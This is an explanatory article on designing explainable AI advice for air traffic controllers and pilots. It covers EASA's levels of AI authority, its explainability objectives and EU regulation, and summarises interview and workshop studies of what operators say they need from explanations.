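# User-centred design of explainable AI advice for pilots and air traffic controllers

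## Controllers, pilots and the AI systems that advise them

Explainable AI advice in aviation is advice that a software system gives an air traffic controller or pilot, along with information on how the system arrived at it. The advice may be a turn that keeps two aircraft apart, a landing order for a busy runway or an airport to divert to. User-centred designers start from the work of the operator (the pilot, controller or other aviation worker who receives the advice and acts on it). They ask operators what they need, let them try prototypes and test the system with them before it enters service. Such advice is always a proposal, which the operator may accept, change or reject.

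Aviation has had automation for decades, and much of it needs no AI. According to SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap*, the plan of the European partnership for air traffic management research, simple tasks can reach high levels of automation without AI, while more complex tasks will probably require it. AI would then be used in the situations that operators find hardest to check. Detecting and resolving conflicts between aircraft is one use already being considered, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation for the regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

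### What operators decide, and how fast

An en-route controller looks after a sector, a block of airspace that aircraft cross between airports. The controller must keep every pair of aircraft a minimum distance apart, vertically or horizontally, by telling crews to turn, climb, descend or change speed. A conflict is a predicted breach of that minimum. Radar and flight plans usually reveal a conflict some minutes ahead, which leaves time to weigh two or three solutions, but the controller must also watch the rest of the sector and talk on the radio. A jet at 450 knots covers 5 nautical miles in 40 seconds, so a late decision leaves few options.

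A tower controller decides who may use the runway and in what order, sometimes with a margin of only seconds. If a landed aircraft is slow to leave the runway, the next one has to abandon its approach and climb away. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) describes a prototype from HAIKU, an EU-funded research project. Its Intelligent Sequence Assistant uses a neural network, a model that learns from examples, to work out the order of arrivals and departures on a single runway, and puts a number on each aircraft's electronic strip. In Kirwan's example, an arriving aircraft flies faster than forecast, which leaves too small a gap for a waiting departure. The assistant moves the arrival ahead of the departure, and the controller can call up the reason. If the controller does nothing for a short time, the new order takes effect.

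A flight crew manages one aircraft, but over a wider range of timescales. After a sudden event such as a lightning strike, a startled pilot may think less clearly for about 20 seconds, and a HAIKU prototype for that case highlights the instrument the pilot should be looking at. When weather closes both the destination and the planned alternate, a crew can need 12 to 15 minutes to find a suitable airport, because it has to consider fuel, runway, ground handling and the passengers' onward journeys. COMBI, another HAIKU prototype, offers up to three airports in under a minute, and the crew can question its selection. This saves considerable time, but the crew no longer gets to know the alternatives by working through them itself.

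Responsibility stays with the controller and the pilot. The controller answers for separation in the sector, while the pilot-in-command has the final say over the aircraft and may depart from an instruction in an emergency. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), EASA expects no change in accountability where an AI system only advises or acts under the operator's full oversight. The person responsible for a decision may therefore have only seconds to judge a proposal based on more data than anyone could read in that time.

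### Two aircraft on crossing tracks

Suppose two aircraft are flying at the same level, one east and the other north, on tracks that cross. The required separation is 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres), a common minimum where controllers have radar. At their present speeds, the aircraft will pass closer than that. An AI system detects the conflict and proposes delaying the northbound aircraft so that the eastbound one crosses first.

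The proposal is easy to understand, but the controller cannot tell from it why the northbound aircraft should wait rather than the other, how much room the delay will leave, whether the system took account of a third aircraft coming up behind, or whether a climb would have solved the problem with a single radio call. Given time, the controller could work out most of this from the radar screen. It is harder to decide how much of it the advice should include, because every extra line on the display takes attention away from the other traffic.

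### Written rules and learned models

A conventional conflict detector follows rules that people wrote. It might extend two aircraft's tracks at their present speeds, compute the smallest distance between them and raise an alert if that distance is below 5 nautical miles. The same inputs always produce the same alert, and anyone can trace it to the line of code responsible. Kirwan regards such code as fully explainable, however complex, at least to a software analyst. But operators have had trouble with rule-based automation too. After airlines introduced "glass" cockpits, which replaced dials with computer screens, automation played a part in a spate of accidents.

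A learned model gets its behaviour from data. In supervised learning, the method EASA treats most fully in Issue 02, developers collect examples labelled with the right answer. For the crossing aircraft, one example might be a past traffic situation paired with the instruction an experienced controller gave. The model takes in positions, speeds and routes and produces an instruction. A cost function measures how far this instruction is from the controller's, and the learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce the difference across the data. Developers then freeze the model before approval. Issue 02 does not cover models that keep learning in service.

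The result is a large set of numbers, none of which represents a reason. An engineer can trace every multiplication that led to "delay the northbound aircraft" and still not know whether the wind, the third aircraft or some habit of the controllers in the training data was the deciding factor. EASA attributes this difficulty to the complexity of the models and their statistical origin. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also warns that a written specification may not fully describe what such a system will do, and that changes in operating conditions or data quality can disrupt it. If the training data included few crossings in strong wind, the advice on a windy day may be poor but look exactly like the advice on a calm day.

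Kirwan concludes that no amount of theoretical training would let pilots follow the calculation unless the system also supplies an explanation. That seems right about the calculation, but less obviously right about the system's behaviour. A controller might learn from practice that the system tends to delay the slower aircraft, and find that useful, without knowing its parameters.

EASA's definition of AI covers learned models, systems that draw inferences from an explicit store of facts and rules, and hybrids of the two. It is unsettled whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, may be used to advise pilots and controllers. Kirwan writes that EU law currently bars them from safety-critical systems, but EASA includes them among the hybrid techniques it plans to cover, which is hard to reconcile with a complete ban.

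### Situation awareness and trust

To judge advice, an operator needs a picture of the situation that does not come from the advice itself. EASA uses the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which is perceiving the elements in the surroundings, understanding what they mean and projecting their state in the near future. In the crossing example, the controller notices two aircraft at the same level, recognises that their tracks cross and foresees that they will pass too close. A controller who only reads "delay the northbound aircraft" can give the correct instruction without any of this awareness. Kirwan sees a real danger that opaque systems will erode operators' awareness of what is happening around them and of what the AI is trying to do.

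Overreliance means accepting AI advice that the operator could have recognised as wrong. EASA defines it more loosely, as relying on, depending on or trusting in the system to excess, which is hard to measure in an experiment. The narrower definition also distinguishes overreliance from less frequent checking. Zhong, Goh and Woo, in *Heading Toward Trusted ATCO-AI Systems*, a review of research up to about 2021, report that operators look at the raw data less often when they use automation than when they work by hand, and less often when the automation is more reliable. Researchers commonly infer complacency from such figures, but checking a reliable tool less often may be a sensible use of attention. It becomes overreliance when the operator misses an error that a reasonable check would have caught.

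The opposite failure is underuse, which means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Zhong and colleagues describe the "cry wolf effect", in which users ignore a system's warnings because they no longer trust it. Distrust can also persist when a system makes no errors. In a simulation by Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), which the review cites, trust ratings for an automated conflict detection aid were not high even though the aid was always right.

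Trust calibration aims to avoid both failures by matching an operator's trust to how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Suppose the system is right in 99 of 100 ordinary crossings but only in half of those near a thunderstorm. No single level of trust fits both, and an operator who knows only the average will trust the system too much near storms. Zhong and colleagues use a somewhat different idea of calibration, in which the trust people have beforehand matches the trust they form through use. A controller could meet that standard after a month of fair weather and still be badly calibrated for the first storm.

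### Explanations for operators and for engineers

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an AI application produces its results, with a level of detail and a timing that suit them. The right detail and timing depend on the person's job. Operational explainability is for the operator, who wants to understand an action and anticipate the next one. Development explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and, after an accident, safety investigators. These groups can spend weeks finding out which inputs drive which outputs, where the model stops working and whether the data contain a bias.

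One of EASA's worked cases includes explanations for both engineers and pilots. Daedalean, a company that builds camera-based systems for aircraft, developed a landing aid whose neural network finds the four corners of the runway in a video image. Engineers get saliency analysis, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output. It could reveal, for instance, that the network depends on an object next to the runway. The pilot, who would have little use for a saliency map on final approach, gets an enlarged picture of the runway with the corners marked where the system has placed them, along with a measure of uncertainty. If the marks sit on the real corners, the guidance is accurate, and the pilot can check that at a glance.

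Transparency, unlike explainability, means showing what a system is doing and how it works, whether or not the operator can make sense of it. In the crossing example, a display of forty candidate manoeuvres with a numerical score for each would be highly transparent, but a busy controller might learn nothing from it. A one-line explanation that turning the eastbound aircraft would bring it too close to a third one would reveal almost nothing about how the model works, but it would answer the controller's question. That reason must have played a part in producing the advice. A plausible reason that did not would fail EASA's requirement that the information be reliable, and could encourage the operator to accept a mistake. Researchers often use the two terms interchangeably, so an experiment on "explanations" may have varied only how much information was on the screen.

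### EASA's levels of AI

How much an operator needs to know also depends on who decides and who acts. EASA's 2024 concept paper sorts AI systems by how much authority the operator keeps, meaning the ability to decide without the other party's approval. The examples below come from that paper, except for the drone at Level 3B, which is an added illustration. Camera-based landing guidance fits the paper's description of Level 1A if it only gives the pilot information.

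| Level | EASA's name in 2024 | What the AI system does | Operator's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full | Camera-based landing guidance |
| 1B | Human assistance | Supports a decision | Full | Picking a radio frequency out of a controller's message and suggesting it to the pilot |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Acts automatically under the operator's direction | Full | Configuring the aircraft for its approach |
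| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Decides and acts under supervision, and shares tasks that can shift in real time | Partial | Virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts, with a person who can step in after an alert | Limited | Drone fleet whose supervisor can end a single flight |
| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts alone | Not applicable | Delivery drone whose flight nobody can interrupt |

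The proposal to delay the northbound aircraft belongs at Level 1B as long as the controller gives the instruction. It would move to 2A if the system itself sent the instruction to the aircraft and the controller could only stop it. Kirwan places the runway assistant at 2A for that reason.

The borders between levels are not always clear. EASA classes the radio aid as 1B even if the avionics load the frequency automatically once the pilot has accepted it, but classes automatic approach configuration as 2A even when the pilot made the decision. Kirwan rates COMBI as 2A/2B because the crew can negotiate with it, although a crew that picks one of three airports fits EASA's wording for 1B quite well. EASA tells applicants who are in doubt to assume the higher level. Readers of the research can often learn more from a plain account of who acts, and what happens if the operator does nothing, than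 from the label.

EASA has since added Level 0 below the existing levels. Its September 2026 paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities describes four broad levels, without the A and B divisions. Level 0, "non-decisional information automation", covers systems that gather and analyse information with no direct contact with an operator and no link to a decision. Level 1 is now "AI augmentation and assistance", Level 2 "human-AI cooperation or collaboration" and Level 3 "advanced automation". EASA (2026) had used much the same terms in June, when it opened Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. That draft addresses Level 3 substantively, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. At Level 0 there is no operator to receive an explanation, so operational explainability is a design problem only from Level 1 upwards.

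## The case for explaining advice, and the rules that follow from it

### Responsibility and the need for reasons

Arguments for explaining AI advice usually start from responsibility. A controller who accepts an AI proposal to delay an aircraft is still responsible for keeping it separated from other traffic. Holding the controller responsible makes sense only if they had a real chance to reject a bad proposal, which requires some grounds for judging it while there is still time to act. A bad instruction from a learned model looks just like a good one, so the system should also give its reasons.

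The last step is the least secure, because a controller can also judge advice by the radar screen and the system's past record. Reasons matter to the extent that these are not enough. The radar screen is insufficient if the advice depends on winds at altitude or on traffic that has yet to enter the sector, and the past record helps little if today's situation differs from those it covers. The case for explanation is therefore strongest in complex situations, which is also where aviation will need AI, according to SESAR JU's roadmap.

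Supporters mainly hope that explanations will expose errors. If the system reports that it has allowed for a strong tailwind behind an eastbound aircraft, a controller who has just heard a pilot report calm air knows that something is wrong. EASA gives a similar example from the cockpit, where weather data can come from sources of differing reliability, so each pilot needs to know which source the other used. Explanations might also help users calibrate their trust. A controller who sees that one answer rests on a doubtful storm forecast can discount it without distrusting the system in clear weather.

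Crews and controllers often have a colleague cross-check a decision. EASA points out that this makes errors less likely and also keeps the colleague aware of what is going on. A controller may maintain situation awareness in the same way by checking the reasons for an AI proposal against the traffic, but perhaps not by merely reading them.

EASA bases its case for explanations more on cooperation than on responsibility. As AI systems gain authority, operators will know less about the logic behind automatic decisions. That could make operators and AI systems work together less efficiently and reduce operators' trust, so the systems will have to explain what they do.

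The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, takes a stricter position than EASA. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the training trade press, the ECA calls "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It also wants their workings open to scrutiny after a failure, which would serve investigators as much as pilots. A strict reading of this standard would exclude most neural networks, whatever they displayed to the crew, but EASA's approach would allow a network that nobody fully understands if the operator gets information good enough to judge its output.

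### Objections to explaining

An explanation takes time to read, and the aircraft keep moving. Two jets at 450 knots, heading at right angles for the same point, come almost 1.8 nautical miles closer during ten seconds of reading. That is more than a third of the required separation. The controller also has other aircraft to watch. EASA warns that a detailed explanation can carry a "significant cognitive cost", and it sees no need for a real-time explanation, or benefit from one, when the situation is time-critical.

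Explanations could also make bad advice more convincing. If the system has the wrong wind data, an explanation built from that data will repeat the mistake. A controller who would otherwise have studied the radar may see a sensible reason on the screen and not check further. This can happen even when the reason is true. There may be a third aircraft behind the eastbound one, but delaying the northbound aircraft may still be the wrong solution. In that case the explanation has increased the overreliance it was supposed to prevent. Researchers would need experiments to find out how often this happens.

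The strongest argument against explaining advice may be that people already depend on systems that explain nothing. An airliner's collision avoidance system orders a climb or descent without giving reasons, and crews follow it within seconds because they have trained to do so and know its record. Making a system more accurate could also prevent more errors than adding explanations. Suppose a system gives 10 wrong answers in 1,000, and explanations help controllers catch half of them, so five get through. If the developers instead spend the money on the model and cut its errors to 1 in 1,000, only one gets through.

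EASA acknowledges that explanation is only one of several contributors to trust. The others include the operator's earlier experience, the maturity of the system, a run of good results, predictable decisions and assurance that the system is reliable. EASA adds that some explanations, such as one warning of a malfunction, will not raise trust. This is appropriate if the aim is to match trust to reliability, but parts of the concept paper treat higher trust as the goal. EASA was more balanced in September 2026, when it named both over-trust and under-trust as problems for AI assurance.

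Explanations can also be unfair to operators by shifting blame onto them without giving them more control. After an incident, an employer could say that the reasons were on the screen and the controller should have spotted the flaw, even if no controller could have done so in the time available.

These objections seem right about the last seconds before a loss of separation, and about advice that an operator can check at a glance. They are weaker for slower decisions. A crew choosing a diversion airport has minutes, and the best choice depends on how it weighs fuel margins against the passengers' onward journeys. A high success rate doesn't settle which airport is best, because the developers and the crew may define success differently. The argument from arithmetic also assumes that developers can find and remove the remaining errors, which will be hardest for rare conditions, where they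 have little data. Whether an explanation helps the operator catch those errors depends largely on whether the operator has independent information to compare it with, and whether wrong advice tends to come with an explanation that looks odd.

### EASA's objectives, applied to the crossing aircraft

EASA's 2024 concept paper turns the case for explanation into numbered objectives for the "applicant", the organisation seeking approval for a system. Most objectives have an "anticipated means of compliance", which describes how the applicant might meet them. EASA divides explainability into understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity so that an assessor can examine it. Objectives EXP-10 to EXP-17 cover these attributes, and EXP-18 and EXP-19 cover warnings about the system's limits.

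Under EXP-10, the applicant should characterise the need for explanation for each output relevant to the operator's task. In the crossing example, the system produces a conflict alert and a proposal. The alert needs little explanation because the controller can see two aircraft at the same level on crossing tracks, but the proposal to delay one of them needs more.

Under EXP-11, explanations must be clear and unambiguous, and must help the operator carry out the task. "Delay the northbound aircraft" would probably fail this requirement, because a controller cannot simply tell a pilot to delay. The system would have to specify a speed or a turn.

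Under EXP-12, EASA calls an explanation relevant if the recipient can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate, and suggests six kinds of content. The examples on the right illustrate these for the two crossing aircraft.

| Content EASA suggests | What it might be for the crossing aircraft |
|---|---|
| Goal | Keep the two at least 5 nautical miles apart |
| Assumptions and context of the training | The model learned from few crossings in strong wind |
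| Usual way of reasoning | Turning the eastbound aircraft would bring it too close to a third one |
| Contextual elements | The third aircraft, the wind and both planned routes |
| Strategic trade-offs | A minute's delay costs less fuel than a climb |
| Data sources | Radar positions, and forecast wind instead of wind measured by aircraft |

Showing all six together would overcrowd the display. The controller could learn the goal and the training background before the first shift, and the data sources matter mainly when they disagree. That leaves the third aircraft and perhaps the cost of a climb for the screen. The list lacks one useful item, the margin. If both aircraft fly at 450 knots and would have reached the crossing point together, a one-minute delay leaves them about 5.3 nautical miles apart at their closest. From that figure, the controller would see at once that the plan has almost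 no room for error.

Under EXP-13, the applicant should adapt the explanation's level of abstraction, by which EASA means the amount of detail, to the task, the situation, the operator's expertise and the general trust in the system. A novice may need details that an expert would find tiresome. With eight minutes to go and a quiet sector, the controller could get the reason, the margin and the rejected alternatives, but may be able to absorb only an instruction and a distance when ninety seconds remain. An explanation that is too short for the operator to understand can also cause delay.

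EASA reasons that operators who trust a system might accept less detail in its explanations, while those with low trust might ask for more until they can accept the decision. That describes what operators are likely to want, but it could do harm as a design rule, because those who trust the system too much would get the least information to help them realise it.

Under EXP-14, operators should be able to adjust the amount of detail where the system allows customisation. EASA describes three ways this could work: designers set a default, operators choose a setting beforehand, or the system adapts to the situation within limits fixed in its design. Automatic adaptation would suit the crossing example, since a controller with ninety seconds left has no time to change settings. But it also makes omissions ambiguous. If the third aircraft is missing from the explanation, the controller must know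 whether the system classed it as irrelevant or left it out to save space.

EXP-15 covers timing, and EXP-16 adds that operators should be able to request an explanation or more detail. EASA starts before the operation with what it calls latent explainability, the knowledge from training that lets operators interpret the system's behaviour for themselves. During the operation, operators should receive information before any action that affects how the flight or traffic proceeds. For example, if a system can lower an aircraft's landing gear, the crew should know in advance, because the gear changes the aircraft's performance and an unannounced change could startle them. Operators should receive strategic information with a long-term effect during the action. Other explanations can wait until afterwards, for instance when an operator asks for one or when events moved too fast for the operator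 to read it.

For the crossing aircraft, the reason should appear with the proposal, while the controller can still choose differently. The answer to "why not a climb?" can appear later, if the controller presses a button for it. The guidance is less helpful for a late conflict, such as one ninety seconds away, which is both tactical and time-critical. EASA wants information on short-term tactical steps to come before the action, but finds no benefit in real-time explanation when time is critical. The sensible reading is that the controller should already know from training how the system handles late conflicts, and should get the full reasons afterwards.

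EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that the explanation of each relevant output is valid. This requirement is the safeguard against plausible but false reasons, but it is a single sentence with no means of compliance of its own. EASA notes, however, that methods developed for engineers may help to meet some of the operational objectives. One possible check is to delete the third aircraft from the input and run the model again. If the advice stays the same, the third aircraft was probably not the reason for it, although it could have been one of two reasons that were each sufficient.

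The last two objectives deal with warnings. Developers define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system should work. The system monitors whether it is still inside that range and the confidence level of its outputs. Under EXP-18, training and instructions must include procedures for responding to the results of this monitoring. EXP-19 requires that operators be told of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct the situation. If winds were stronger than the model had learned to handle, the controller would see a warning and work out the crossing by hand. Such a warning gives no reason for any particular piece of advice, but it may calibrate trust better than a well-written reason would.

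Relevance, as EXP-12 defines it, depends on what operators can do with an explanation, and argument or regulation cannot establish this. An applicant could display clear, valid reasons at the right moment, and controllers might still accept as much bad advice as before. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to give operators good and bad advice, with and without explanations, and count their mistakes.

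### How the need changes with the AI's authority

The objectives matter more for some systems than for others. At Level 1A, EASA sees no need for explanation beyond what existing human-factors rules require. Its example is a tool that analyses climb profiles while a controller checks the intermediate levels of a climb instruction. From Level 1B upwards, the operator needs explanations to make decisions, for instance about a diversion route or an improved arrival sequence.

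At Level 2A the operator needs feedback early enough to double-check the system's action or veto it. At Level 2B the operator needs much more, because the operator and the system may have to negotiate. If the system's solution to a complex situation differs from the controller's, EASA wants the system to propose an alternative, set out the consequences in terms such as time, workload and route miles, and make its reasons available. The system must also be able to act on a refusal. At Level 3A the supervisor needs enough information to override a decision. Level 3B has no operator, so this need does not arise.

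EASA's table lists conflict detection and resolution as an example of Level 2A, but does not describe the tool. The proposal for the crossing aircraft stays at Level 1B as long as the controller gives the instruction. The difference mainly affects timing. A controller who is still reading at Level 1B has not agreed to anything, but at Level 2A silence may count as consent, so the explanation has to arrive early enough for the controller to refuse.

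### From guidance to binding rules

None of these objectives is binding yet. A concept paper shows applicants what the regulator is likely to ask for. The binding requirements will come in two steps from an EASA project called RMT.0742.

EASA took the first step on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which responds to the EU's AI Act with what EASA describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, with guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA told Halldale that operational explainability and human-centred design are "key elements" in ensuring operators understand a system's limitations and can step in safely. That wording emphasises the system's limitations over the reasons for its output, so it is closer to EXP-19 than to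 EXP-12. The proposal also initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be, and it rules out learning in service.

The consultation closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA will then use a second proposal, planned for 2026 but still to come in September, to add the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. It intends to amend several regulations, including those on aircrew, controller licensing, air traffic management and aerodromes. This second step may matter more to pilots and controllers than the first, since it could change what they have to know to hold a licence.

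Besides covering Level 3, the June 2026 draft of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, extends the framework to further techniques. According to EASA, these include reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge. The techniques raise different problems for explanation. A symbolic system can list the facts and rules it used, although the list may be too long for a controller to read. A model trained by reinforcement learning has learned to choose actions that earn high rewards, and there may be no reason for its choices that a controller would recognise.

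The draft keeps the distinction between operational and development explainability, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on its opening chapters. The main novelty for operators is two kinds of oversight at Level 3: "remote oversight", in which a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert, and "delegated oversight", in which an independent technical system does the monitoring. Unlike the controller in the crossing example, a remote supervisor who responds to an alert has not been following the traffic, and so needs the whole situation explained before the proposal. The draft would also let applicants claim a "net safety benefit". If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the assurance level it requires by one step, though never for the most catastrophic kinds of failure. This gives some weight to the argument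 that proven performance matters more than insight into the model.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies to aviation indirectly. Its Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's aviation safety law, so that aviation rules on AI must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA is drafting the specifications to implement this, so a company building a conflict-resolution tool would deal mainly with EASA's version of those requirements.

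EASA's version will need to be more specific than the original Act. Burden, Steghöfer and Kühl (2025) observe that the Act sets obligations without concrete technical requirements, and that it regulates relations between "providers" and "deployers" but makes little provision for the people who use a system. In air traffic control, the deployer would normally be the controllers' employer, which could receive full documentation while the controllers receive nothing useful.

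The EU has since postponed part of the Act through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. It delays the high-risk obligations by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III and by 12 months for the products covered by Annex I, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Civil aviation comes under Annex I, so the later date is the relevant one, although the requirements will affect operators only once EASA's own rules apply. The Omnibus also amends the aviation Basic Regulation, as its full title in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) shows.

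The Omnibus negotiations also touched on which advisory systems count as high-risk, which depends partly on whether a system is a "safety component". The May compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) ties the term to the provider's intended purpose, which must be to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. It excludes systems meant solely for user assistance, performance optimisation or efficiency. A tool that proposes how to keep two aircraft apart clearly has a safety purpose. A runway sequencing assistant is harder to classify because its maker could present it as a way to reduce delays, even though a bad sequence can leave too small a gap between a landing and a departure. EXP-10 avoids this difficulty because its test is whether an output bears on the operator's task, whatever the maker calls the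 product.

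## What controllers and pilots say they need

A design team can ask operators what they would want explained before it has a working system to test. Researchers have done this through interviews, workshops, questionnaires, and sessions where operators think aloud while they watch or try a prototype. The answers show what a "relevant" explanation might contain, and some contradict what EASA expects operators to want.

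### Eleven reasons to want an explanation

*Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have mostly designed explanations by intuition and consulted air traffic controllers (ATCOs) only at the end. In some earlier simulator studies, controllers preferred displays with no explanation. The team therefore asked eight licensed controllers whether they needed explanations at all. They came from four nations and had an average of 7.8 years of experience, and three were instructors. Each took part in an online session of 2 to 3.5 hours.

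The controllers imagined a busy sector at peak traffic, where an AI system had detected a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing the other's altitude. The researchers went through eleven goals that a controller might have at that point, in a random order for each person. For each goal, they asked whether the controller would accept the advice, whether an explanation was necessary and what it should contain.

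| Controller's goal | Wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Write a report on the decision | 8 of 8 |
| Justify the decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
| Learn new solutions from the AI | 6 of 8 |
| Understand why two similar conflicts got different advice | 6 of 8 |
| Make sure the advice is safe | Strong demand |
| Find out whether the AI is biased, for instance towards higher aircraft | Strong demand |
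| Resolve a disagreement with the AI | 4 of 8 |
| Improve the advice slightly | 4 of 8 |
| Weigh the effect on another sector | 4 of 8 |
| Decide whether to trust an unfamiliar system | 1 of 8, and 2 more on request |
| Act on advice the controller already agrees with | 0 of 8, and 1 on request |

The unanimous result for reports is less useful to a designer than it looks, because much of what the controllers wanted was help documenting their own decisions, such as automatic transcripts, a replay of the traffic and references to the regulations. Two said the AI could write the report in a way that protected them. This kind of help is different from explaining how the AI reached its advice, and the two could conflict after an incident.

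The controllers ranked safety as the most important goal, with a median rank of 1.5 out of 11, and reports and supervisors as the least important, with medians of 9.25 and 9.5. They thought paperwork was more a matter for managers and made no direct difference to live traffic. A team that simply counted requests would therefore start with the explanations controllers consider least important. The differences in ranking were not statistically significant (p = 0.098), but a test on eight people can detect only large differences.

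When asked about unfamiliar systems, five of the eight saw no need for an explanation if they doubted the AI, although EASA expects operators with low trust to ask for more detail. One reasoned that a person who distrusts the system will distrust its explanation too. One controller said they would need a more detailed explanation to be convinced, but most would apparently just solve the conflict themselves. If so, explanations will do little for a new system until controllers have seen it perform well.

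### When to explain

Controllers who agreed with the advice had usually worked out a reason for it already. Controllers became curious when the AI did something unexpected. One wanted to ask, "What was its perspective? What did it see?" Fennedy and colleagues conclude that explanations should be contrastive, giving the reasons the system chose its solution over the one the controller had in mind.

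The system has no access to the plan the controller had in mind. The controller could type it in, but that takes time, or the system could infer it from what controllers usually do. The interviewees preferred to request explanations themselves. One suggested a "Why?" button that would bring up a short text or highlight the relevant traffic on the radar screen. Others wanted to switch explanations on and off, and one said that keywords would be enough. One controller saw no point in reading an explanation after rejecting the advice, while another thought that it might lead them to reverse the decision.

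If the AI's reasons appear only when the controller presses a button, a controller who agrees with wrong advice has no reason to press it. This can happen when both the controller and the AI have overlooked a third aircraft. Fennedy and colleagues make a related point about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. It seems sensible to leave most reasons behind a button but to show warnings automatically, including one for a small margin.

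The controllers suggested attaching longer explanations, with pictures of the situation, to radar replays. Two said that learning from the AI or comparing similar cases should wait until after the shift. Explanations could also be useful in training. The interviewees recalled that instructors explained the same scenario in different ways, and that some trainees kept quiet for fear of asking a foolish question.

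### Controllers watching an AI at work

The controllers in those interviews had to imagine the AI. For *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) showed UK controllers two real AI agents handling a simulated sector and asked them to think aloud. One, Hawk, follows rules and decides one instruction at a time. The other, Falcon, uses optimisation to plan the routes of many aircraft together. Both highlighted the "relevant aircraft", those that limited what the agent could do with a selected flight. Falcon also drew its complete plans.

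The highlighting helped the controllers find mistakes. Hawk had marked an aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it, but the second aircraft was only 12 knots faster, which closes the gap by one nautical mile every five minutes. The controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious. In another case, Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that a competent controller would have returned to its own navigation, and the controllers could not see why.

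Falcon's full plans got a mixed reception. One comment was that they were "a lot to interpret", and the controllers found Hawk easier to follow. The controllers were only watching, and would have had even less attention to spare for Falcon's plans if they had been handling traffic themselves.

Understanding the AI did not necessarily make the controllers trust it. One described becoming more negative as an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues report that controllers may not trust even a transparent and safe agent if its work falls short of what they regard as good controlling. These findings are preliminary, but they suggest that designers should ask controllers about the quality of the advice before asking how to explain it.

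### Limits on handing over tasks

Controllers have also said what they would let an assistant do without them. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops on CODA, a digital assistant for en-route controllers. The team came from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and the French civil aviation university ENAC, which hosted the workshops in Toulouse. The participants were eight controllers, all ENAC instructors with more than 15 years of experience, and some students.

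CODA is meant for routine work, such as changing an aircraft's transponder code or preparing a handover to the next sector. It has three modes. In Manual mode it monitors and informs, in Proactive-Light it offers to take over a task and waits for approval, and in Proactive-Strong it takes over the task unless the controller vetoes it. The controller always remains responsible for separation, and CODA does not act on any flight in a suspected conflict.

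The controllers welcomed help with routine tasks but said that no fixed list could define which tasks are routine. A speed change might be suitable for CODA if it is meant to smooth the traffic flow, but would not be if it is meant to keep two aircraft apart. Even a harmless task can be part of a plan that the system has no information about, for instance when a controller is delaying an instruction to keep an option open.

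Controllers criticised the timing most sharply. The prototype gave them five seconds to veto a takeover, which they called "much too short". They said ten seconds would be better and fifteen better still, and they wanted to be able to take a task back until CODA had started on it. A controller in the middle of a radio call could easily miss a five-second window. The same problem could arise with HAIKU's runway assistant, which also goes ahead if no one objects.

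They also asked for a preview of mode changes five to six minutes in advance, because that is roughly how far ahead they plan. They found three minutes uncomfortable. The figures for the veto and the preview come from the last workshop, which only two of the expert controllers attended, so they are starting points for a simulator trial.

The controllers wanted to know what CODA was doing and what its task codes meant, but they did not ask for more explanation or want to lose time checking the system. CODA also estimates the controller's own fatigue and workload, and for these estimates they preferred a single word, "FATIGUE", with details available on request. Veyrié and colleagues reduced the explanations to five questions: what changed, which flight or task is affected, why now, what happens next, and what the controller can do about it. Only "why now" is about reasons; the other four are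 about keeping control, which may matter more when the task is routine.

### Pilots worry about extra work

An early interview study with pilots also found that explanation was not their main concern. For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann (2021) interviewed three test pilots and a former airline pilot for about an hour and a half each. The pilots were open to AI and thought it would help when a flight went to plan. But they feared it would become a burden when something went wrong, because they would have to dismiss unsuitable suggestions or type in information that the system lacked.

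The pilots wanted explanations when the system's suggestion differed from their own view, much as the controllers did four years later. One pilot wanted to understand the reason and then either agree or overrule the system. Another said he does not care whether the hydraulic pressure is 260 or 280 bar, as long as the needle is in the green range. A diversion adviser could similarly show the fuel left on landing against the required reserve, which a pilot can check without reading a sentence.

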